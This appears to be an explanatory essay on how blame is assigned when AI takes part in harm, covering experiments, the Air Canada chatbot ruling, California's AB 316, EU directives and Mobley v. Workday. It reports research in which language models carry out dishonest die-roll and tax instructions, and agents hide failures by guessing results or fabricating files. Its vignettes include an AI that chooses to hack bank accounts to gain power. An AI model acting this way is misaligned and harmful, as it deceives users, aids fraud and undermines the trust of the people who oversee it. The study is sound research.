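The researchers think people are less outraged by an algorithm because they see it as less prejudiced. Participants did rate the algorithm as less prejudiced, and this accounted statistically for their milder outrage. In another study, the researchers varied what participants learned about the programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage at the algorithm averaged 5.52 when the story did not mention the programmers. It rose to 5.83 when they worked for a firm known to be hostile to women, almost the same as for a human screener (5.85), and fell to 4.96 when their firm treated women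 equally. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, leniency towards the algorithm was greatest in those who said they knew most about AI.

People can reasonably be angrier at someone who acts from prejudice than at a program that has no feelings about women. But the rejected applicants lose the same jobs either way, and the company chose the program, so the leniency is harder to defend if people extend it to the company.

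Results are mixed on whether observers blame a company less when an algorithm discriminates. In one study, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a human screener. After they heard about it, anger averaged 65 at the company with the algorithm and 60 at the other, not a significant difference. When other participants compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly, at 54 against 60. In the last study, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

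People may be more willing to condemn discrimination by a machine when they can blame somebody behind it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the explanation for its decision was discriminatory, but they did not blame the system more.

### Changing how much the AI decides

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much of a crime was the AI system's own decision. They ran five studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the misuse story, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the misalignment story, the user asks it only to make money, and the system decides to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction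 and a person did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Person | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | Person | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Person | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | AI | Person | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction was only to make money, participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to commit the crime, whether that was the person or the AI. When the instruction was to hack, both took part knowingly, and participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the instruction or carried it out. A person also received 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI in the same role.

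With a human user, the effect size for blame was 0.96 in the misuse story and 0.48 in the misalignment story. Carro and Lagnado calculated these from the spread in each participant's own pair of ratings, so they are not directly comparable with Bigman's figures. In another version, the AI also chose its own goal and sought money to gain power. Blame barely changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

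The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the misuse story, the company knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the misalignment story, it had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer about 80 points of blame in both stories. They rated the user as less responsible than in the earlier stories, particularly for misalignment, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

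The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. In the misalignment story, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A more technical account of an incident may therefore make the user seem less responsible.

The role reversal and these last two comparisons share a weakness. Carro and Lagnado compared new participants with those from the second study, who were seven to nine years younger on average. They did not randomly assign people across the studies, so some of the difference in results may come from the participants.

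### Why the results seem to conflict

Awad and Levine compared a person and a machine in the same crash, while Bigman and colleagues compared them in separate stories about the same act. Feier and colleagues compared people who delegated a task with people who relied on their own work. Observers can condemn a machine less than a person in the first two comparisons and still blame someone less for delegating to a machine than for relying on their own work.

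How a machine's involvement affects the blame a person receives depends largely on what the person did. The human driver in Awad's study had a clear duty to avoid the pedestrian and failed, so the machine's mistake was a poor excuse. The delegators in Feier's study had given a puzzle to an algorithm as reliable as they were, which is hard to call wrong. The user in Carro's study received much less blame for asking the AI to make money than for telling it to hack accounts.

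Readers blamed the manufacturers in Awad's stories less than the developer in Carro's. Awad's stories focused on how the car and its driver behaved on the road, while Carro's described a company that ignored its test results or never ran the tests. Readers can only blame a company for decisions they know about. After a real crash, the public may learn about the driver's phone use long before it learns about the company's rules for when the car brakes.

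This account does not explain all the findings. Carro and Lagnado report that Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than they blamed humans, while Qiao and colleagues (2025) found similar ratings for humans and automated systems in healthcare.

### Blame without control

Other experiments come closer to Elish's argument by varying how much the person could do. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites several. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found that people held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because the human seemed to have less control. But Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. In later work, Zhai's team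 found that participants assigned some responsibility even to occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 fire-service personnel at one station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed, and told respondents to assume that the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals.

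| Most responsible party | Ordinary journey | Emergency journey |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Eighteen respondents chose the crew for both journeys, and on average they gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility. They might have to ride in such an ambulance, so they were holding themselves and their colleagues responsible. They may have been thinking of the duties crews have now. One respondent would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

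The survey does not establish that the crew would be a moral crumple zone. It covered only one station, and the questions did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened. Respondents who imagined a crew with an emergency stop button could reasonably expect more of the crew than those who imagined it treating a patient in the back.

There is little evidence about reactions to real crashes. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 analysis of social media comments by Sun, Chen and Zhang, which found that commenters blamed the driving system, the human driver and the vehicle's publicity. The commenters chose to post, so their views are a poor guide to wider public opinion.

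### From ratings to verdicts

A blame rating records what people think, which may differ from what the blamed party deserves. The same rating can also mean different things for a person and a machine. Awad and Levine point out that participants who blame a car may want to punish the company behind it, or may mean only that the car caused the death, as we might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. In the second case, a lower rating for the car does not show that participants are excusing anyone.

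Deciding whether the extra blame for a driver is unfair requires a moral standard as well as the ratings. Someone who thinks that only people and organisations can deserve blame will expect a machine to score lower than its driver, but will not think the manufacturer should be blamed less as a result.

Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient on manufacturers when driver and car had both failed, and suggested that governments might need to set safety standards instead. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* only partly fits that prediction, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but still punished Tesla heavily. Jurors hear evidence from both sides, discuss the case together and follow a judge's instructions, whereas Awad's participants read a short scenario alone.

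## Experiments on delegating dishonesty to machines

Participants in these experiments do the delegating themselves and can gain from a lie or a selfish choice, whereas participants in experiments on blame judge somebody else's conduct. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine lies for them, and how often the machine carries out dishonest requests.

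### Four ways to report a die roll

The researchers used a standard test of cheating, in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. Each participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen, which added up to 35, and earned one US cent for every point reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 American participants either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

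| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each of the ten rolls | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll from 1 to 6 | 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

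In Study 2, which had 801 participants, those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were close to those in Study 1. Dishonest people choosing to delegate can't fully explain the dishonesty among delegators, because nobody in Study 1 had that choice.

The dial did increase cheating, although the 85 per cent of participants who were not honest include people who set it only one notch from full accuracy. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent observed. But random settings would have put only a sixth of the remaining participants at maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between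 a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of counting honest participants.

### The moral cost of stating a lie

Köbis and colleagues think that people often pass up dishonest gains because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who wrote a rule for the program had to state the lie, for example by entering that a 1 should be reported as a 6, while one who turned a dial towards profit only asked for more money. The program then set a target for the total and altered rolls at random until the reports reached it, so the participant never had to decide which roll to lie about. The researchers compare this with a rent-setting algorithm that its maker promoted as a way to raise prices and that fixed prices unlawfully.

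The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described how people do things they would normally condemn. In his account, people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to feel bad if they break them, but they can avoid this feeling without giving up the standards. He called this *moral disengagement* and identified eight ways of doing it. One is *displacement of responsibility*, in which a person sees whoever ordered an act as responsible for it. Another is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which several people share an act and each feels little responsibility for it.

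The usual example of displacement is a soldier who points to an officer's orders, whereas someone using the dial passes the lie down to a subordinate. Bandura's account also covers superiors who approve wrongdoing indirectly and avoid learning the details so that they can later deny having known. The dial gives an ordinary participant the same deniability.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even among people who had to write any lie as an explicit rule, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling several separate lies, or perhaps people mind lying less when a machine makes the report. Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated however they had to give the instructions.

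The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern in the answers. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that delegation makes it easier for people to ignore their moral compass. Her description fits what participants did, but the experiments do not establish what they were thinking.

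### Written instructions to people and machines

People usually delegate in words, and language models let them give a machine the same kind of instruction they would give a person. In Study 3, 390 participants reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and a language model to report them. Going by the writers' stated intentions, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that in the group that wrote rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to (p = 0.12).

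The researchers then recruited 975 people to act as the agents. They did not know whether the writer had been addressing a person or a machine, and they earned five cents for each roll they reported as the writer had intended. Both people and machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about half of the people refused, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent.

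A machine can increase cheating even if people ask it for no more than they would ask of a person, because some human agents refuse. The government removed a similar check from Robodebt when it removed the officers who would have noticed that people owed nothing.

People may be less likely to refuse dishonest instructions in a real workplace than in this experiment. The human agents were helping a stranger who had no power over them, and they could lose at most 50 cents by refusing. An employee who might lose their job has a stronger reason to comply, so the difference in compliance between people and machines could be smaller at work.

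### Warnings and the tax game

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages. The mildest was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and the next pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, where a company sets standing instructions that users don't see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

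The strict message at the end of the user's instructions worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat whichever message it received and wherever the researchers placed it. The other three cheated in most cases unless they received the strict message in the user's instructions. This remedy is awkward because a user who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it.

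Study 4 repeated the test with a lie that had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically clear but small, and independent readers of the instructions did not detect it. The researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited for writing unusable instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

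The models carried out about 60 per cent of fully dishonest instructions in the tax game and about 95 per cent in the die-roll game. People carried out about 25 to 40 per cent across the two games. A strict ban in the user's instructions was again the most effective message.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would comply. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 popular models on a different kind of dishonesty. They gave AI agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically hid their failure by guessing results, switching to other sources or fabricating files. Instructions against this behaviour reduced it only a little, just as warnings mostly had a weak effect in the die-roll game. But these agents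 were deceiving their users, so the study doesn't show whether the same models would cheat on a user's behalf.

### Whether the machine makes the difference

Everyone who delegated in Studies 1 and 2 delegated to a machine, so the experiments can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of giving a vague instruction. A sales manager gives an instruction similar to the dial's when she tells her staff to hit a target and doesn't ask how. To find out whether the machine matters, researchers would need to have some participants use the same dial to instruct a person.

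Study 3 suggests that vagueness matters more, because participants asked people and machines for similar amounts of cheating when the form of instruction was the same. Older research also found that people use human delegates to avoid doing something selfish themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber on dividing money, in which people tended to choose the delegates who would give the least away. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, so delegating to a machine does not increase selfishness in every setting.

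Even if vague instructions account for most of the dishonesty, machines can still make the problem worse. Köbis and colleagues point out that people can instruct software in more ways than they instruct each other, and some of these ways make cheating easier. Machines also make delegation cheap and quick, so people may do it more often. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

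The small stakes also limit what the experiments can show. The most anyone could gain by cheating in the die-roll game was 25 cents, and no identifiable person lost money. Some people might cheat for 25 cents because it seems harmless but never cheat on a tax return, while others might be tempted only by thousands of dollars. Köbis and colleagues note that earlier studies linked behaviour in die-roll games to fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, which makes the results more relevant but does not show how large the effect would be outside the laboratory.

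Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, did compare human and AI delegates, though for a decision that offered participants no personal gain. They asked more than 5,600 people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. Some could leave the choice to another participant, and others could leave it to an AI.

| Sample | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
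|---|---|---|
| Mostly students in Germany | 6.75% | 17% |
| Representative German and US samples | 18.3% | 27.8% |

People may have chosen the AI because they trusted its judgement. In the student sample, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common reason for delegating to a person (44 per cent) than to the AI (19 per cent).

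Hüholt and Szech suspect that this trust was partly a convenient belief. In the representative samples, people who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. The ratings did not differ between real and hypothetical donations among people who could delegate only to a person. Random assignment makes it likely that the real donation caused the higher rating, but the difference is small. A real donation may also have led people to think harder about what an AI could do.

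Delegators felt about 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale than people who made the decision themselves, and the gap was wider for those who used the AI. Since participants chose whether to delegate, those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman looked at whether it matters that people see the machine as an agent. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and somebody else. About 35 per cent chose to have ChatGPT make the transfer, although this took much longer, and they gave away significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary program did the same job. Participants again chose whether to involve the AI, but the more generous ones were the most likely to do so, which makes it harder to argue that its users were more selfish to begin with.

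### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment on decisions made jointly with a machine rather than delegated to it, with 399 participants in Jena, Germany. Some participants decided alone whether to take €12 and leave another person €2, or take €10 and give the other person €10. Others decided with a partner, who was either a human or a computer that made selfish choices as often as people had in an earlier session. The unequal split went ahead only if both partners chose it, and each partner's share was then €12. The computer's share went to a person who had no say in the decision.

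In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, people who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone, as diffusion of responsibility predicts. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a human partner, because a computer can't bear its share of the blame. Those who decided with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 9 points less to 4 points more, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

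Participants felt about 19 points more responsible for the money going to the person beside them when a computer chose in that person's place, so they did not shift all of the responsibility to the computer. This increase is reasonable, because that person could no longer protect their own interests.

People who decided alone made selfish choices least often and those with a human partner made them most often, but neither these differences nor those in guilt were statistically significant. Hüholt and Szech cite this research as showing that sharing a decision with an AI makes people more selfish, which is more than the 2018 results support. In a 2017 conference abstract with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp described a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the 2018 abstract reports no such effect.

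Each participant with a partner could prevent the unequal split by choosing the equal one. Anyone who chose the unequal split and felt less responsible because a computer also had to agree was therefore giving too little weight to a choice that was entirely theirs.

### Taking away an overseer's options

People sometimes feel less responsible because a machine really has taken control away from them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the screen displayed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available.

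The researchers set up the first nine emergencies so that the correct action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with only one action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Ratings did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions.

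The one-action group's answer may not be moral offloading. They could only approve the machine's choice or do nothing, and doing nothing could not save the drone, so they were right to think they had little control. The assessors who had to accept the funding level produced by Australia's aged care algorithm were in a similar position.

The missing responsibility did not clearly move to anyone else. Participants in all groups gave the system's developer similar ratings. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI did not change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

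Restricting people's choices improved safety only when it left them a single action. That group made more correct decisions than the others, but people with two actions did no better than people with six. The simulation involved no real danger, and the participants were not trained overseers, who might make better use of a shorter list of actions.

The results for the groups with more options are more worrying for the fair assignment of blame, because these participants still felt responsible after a crash that none of the available actions could have prevented. An organisation could make its overseers feel responsible by giving them a second button, even if neither button would help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that these should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

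## The Air Canada chatbot and the defence that the machine did it

People who feel less responsible because a machine took part need not say so, but a defendant facing a claim for compensation has a reason to argue that the machine did the harm. The best-known case in which a company seemed to argue this began with a claim for C$880 against Air Canada.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the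 site, where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought both flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after seeing a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". The employee said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

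The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on the linked page and that its tariff, the standard terms for its flights, protected it. It also said it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot.

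Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, noted that the airline did not explain this last argument. "In effect", he wrote, Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one page more than another, or check them against each other. It had not given him the tariff either. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award is probably C$10 short.)

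The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's description of the airline's position. A BBC article attributed the words to the airline. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, quotes that article as its only example of a defendant trying to blame an AI system.

Air Canada may have been making a more ordinary argument, because its list covered human employees as well as the chatbot and reads like a contract clause that excludes liability for what staff tell customers. Without such a clause, calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline, because a company is normally liable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. Kelvin Low, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), picked out the paragraph about the missing tariff as one of the two key passages in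 the decision.

The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling was based on negligence, and because Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, Rivers did not have to decide whether a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would be liable for an unexpected answer. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, so a court could still disagree with Rivers.

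### Whether Air Canada laundered its agency

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, set five conditions for agency laundering, the use of a technology or process to hide one's own responsibility. They illustrate the conditions with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but wants to avoid a quarrel with the people who teach it. The chair appoints a committee whose members are sure to vote for abolition, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

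| Condition | Department chair | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone is morally responsible for an area | The curriculum | Advice about its own fares |
| 2. They give another person, process or thing a causal part in it | Appoints the committee | Puts a chatbot on its website |
| 3. They state or imply that this other party is reliable, neutral or the like | Presents the committee as open-minded | Implies that customers can rely on the chatbot |
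| 4. By doing this, they obscure how far they caused the result | Hides having chosen the members for their votes | Doubtful |
| 5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened | Colleagues never hear the chair's real reasons | Gave a poor account, but had not hidden its part |

The last two conditions distinguish laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who appoints a committee out of a real commitment to democratic government need only explain that choice to colleagues, even if the vote is predictable. Rubel and colleagues argue that Uber met all five conditions when its app encouraged drivers to work at times it predicted would have high "surge" fares. The extra drivers could bring the fares back down, but Uber's chief executive said that the market, not Uber, set the price. Reminding drivers how close they were to an earnings target was not laundering, because Uber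 openly said it did this to keep them driving.

Air Canada's conduct looks more like a bad argument than laundering. Everyone knew who ran the chatbot, an employee had admitted the mistake in writing, and Moffatt easily worked out whom to sue. The airline described its own role poorly to the tribunal, but the chatbot had not misled anyone about that role.

One of Rubel and colleagues' own examples, a toy that learns from its surroundings and injures a child, supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that the manufacturer would meet the fourth condition merely by claiming that the learning process was too opaque for it to foresee the injury. By that standard, a company that really told a tribunal its chatbot was responsible for its own actions could be laundering its agency, however weak the claim. They also allow for people laundering agency unintentionally. But on this reading, whether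 the definition applies depends on what Air Canada actually said, and the published decision contains only Rivers's summary.

### The computer as scapegoat

The habit of blaming computers is older than chatbots. In Nissenbaum's 1996 account, people who have found one explanation for an error tend to underestimate other causes. Computers attract blame because they often do work once done by people in positions of responsibility. Customers who got wrong advice from a clerk blamed the clerk, and software now does the clerk's job.

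Cooper and colleagues updated this account in 2022 for systems that learn from data, whose developers can excuse an error without saying that the computer went wrong. If a tumour-detection program is 94 per cent accurate, its developers can respond to each missed tumour by saying the program is performing as promised, even though people decided that 94 per cent was good enough. Developers can also blame chance, since training the same model on the same data in a different order can change its results. Cooper and colleagues add the reverse case, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer blames the user for errors that its own unclear design encouraged.

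Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, used a similar defence in 2020, when he blamed an algorithm for trouble with school exam grades. Ministers had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual's model used each school's past results to set how many pupils should get each grade, then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. On results day Johnson called the grades "robust" and "dependable". The government abandoned them four days later, and on 26 August he told pupils in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

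This fits the definition of agency laundering better than Air Canada's argument does. Ministers set the aim, and Johnson had vouched for the results. The word "mutant" then suggested that the software had changed by itself, when it had done roughly what ministers asked for. It is less clear whether the fifth condition is met, because the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had already apologised to pupils. The head of Ofqual resigned the day before Johnson's remark, and the government removed the education department's most senior official on the day of the remark. Williamson stayed in office for another year.

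### California removes the defence

California's AB 316 bars defendants from using one version of this excuse in court. The governor signed it in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to a hospital or shop that uses a system as well as the company that built it. According to the Senate analysis, state and local agencies were also expected to face more claims.

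The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. Claimants must still prove their case, and defendants keep their other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They can also argue that somebody else was partly or mainly at fault. Legislators clarified this in September 2025 after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

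The Senate Rules Committee analysis acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with the defence the law removes. Supporters wanted to rule it out before companies spent years testing it in court. The law may also be hard to apply in borderline cases. A defendant can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, because that is evidence about foreseeability. A lawyer can easily recast the first argument as the second, although the second invites questions about what testing the defendant did.

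### The European Union's two directives

The European Union started from product safety. Its new Product Liability Directive, agreed in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

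Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A defendant can rebut either presumption.

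Manufacturers cannot escape liability merely because a system learned something after they sold it. In judging whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control, though member states may withdraw this defence in some circumstances.

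The directive would not have helped Moffatt. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It is also aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so it usually does not apply to a company that only uses an AI system.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It dealt with fault-based claims, including claims against users of AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims over a chatbot's bad advice or a discriminatory screening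 program therefore still depend largely on national law.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, an American supplier, and was rejected for all of them, sometimes within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026, citing Reuters). He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Others have since joined the lawsuit and added claims of sex discrimination.

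Workday replied that it was not the employer, and employment law mainly binds employers. But Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the federal statutes define an employer to include its agents. An agent in this legal sense acts on another's behalf, and the alleged agent is Workday the company, not its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on this basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting candidates and moving them forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

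In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities.

The applicants asked in September to bring most of their claims as a class action. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, summarise the applicants' evidence, which includes rejection rates for Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations from what the experts expected. That figure makes chance an implausible explanation, but it does not show what caused the disparity. Nor does it show how large the disparity is, because even a small difference can produce such a figure when there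 are enough applications. The applicants also point to quick rejections at night and at weekends, when recruiters are unlikely to have been reading applications.

Workday opposed the motion on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people claiming age discrimination. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age-discrimination group. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

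Air Canada seemed to say that its chatbot was responsible, whereas Workday says that recruiters, not its software, made every choice. AB 316 does not forbid Workday's argument, because Workday is not claiming that the AI acted alone. Workday may be right about many of its customers, since the software rejects nobody if a recruiter reads every application and ignores the score. But when recruiters never open the low-scoring applications, those applicants have in effect been rejected by the software. The employers and Workday hold the records that could show which happened, much as Fujitsu held the fault reports that subpostmasters needed.

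### Deployers who could not have prevented the harm

AB 316 could be unfair to a business that uses an AI system it cannot inspect. Suppose a small letting agency rents a chatbot from a large supplier. The supplier changes the underlying model without the agency's knowledge, and the chatbot then tells a tenant that the smell of gas in her kitchen is harmless. If the gas explodes, the agency is the obvious party to sue because its name is on the website.

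The law does not make the agency liable just for using the chatbot. In an ordinary negligence claim, the tenant must show that the agency was careless, and the agency can reply that it tested the chatbot, received no complaints and had no warning of the change.

The agency faces a greater financial risk if a court finds it slightly at fault. Under California's general rules, a claimant can collect all her medical bills and lost wages from any party at fault, though each party pays only its share of the damages for pain and suffering. An agency that was 10 per cent to blame might have to cover those bills and wages in full and then try to recover the supplier's share. It might recover nothing if the supplier was bankrupt or the contract excluded the supplier's liability. Cooper and colleagues, again following Nissenbaum, count such disclaimers among the barriers to accountability, because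 software companies use them to keep the benefits of ownership while avoiding the costs of failure.

Leaving the loss with the tenant would be worse, since she had even less control than the agency. The agency chose to let a chatbot answer safety questions and could have limited it to questions about rent. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. The supplier will usually be best placed to prevent harm from a hidden fault in a model, but a business that uses the model is often better placed to prevent mistakes about its own affairs. Air Canada needed no technical knowledge to compare the chatbot's answer with its own web page.

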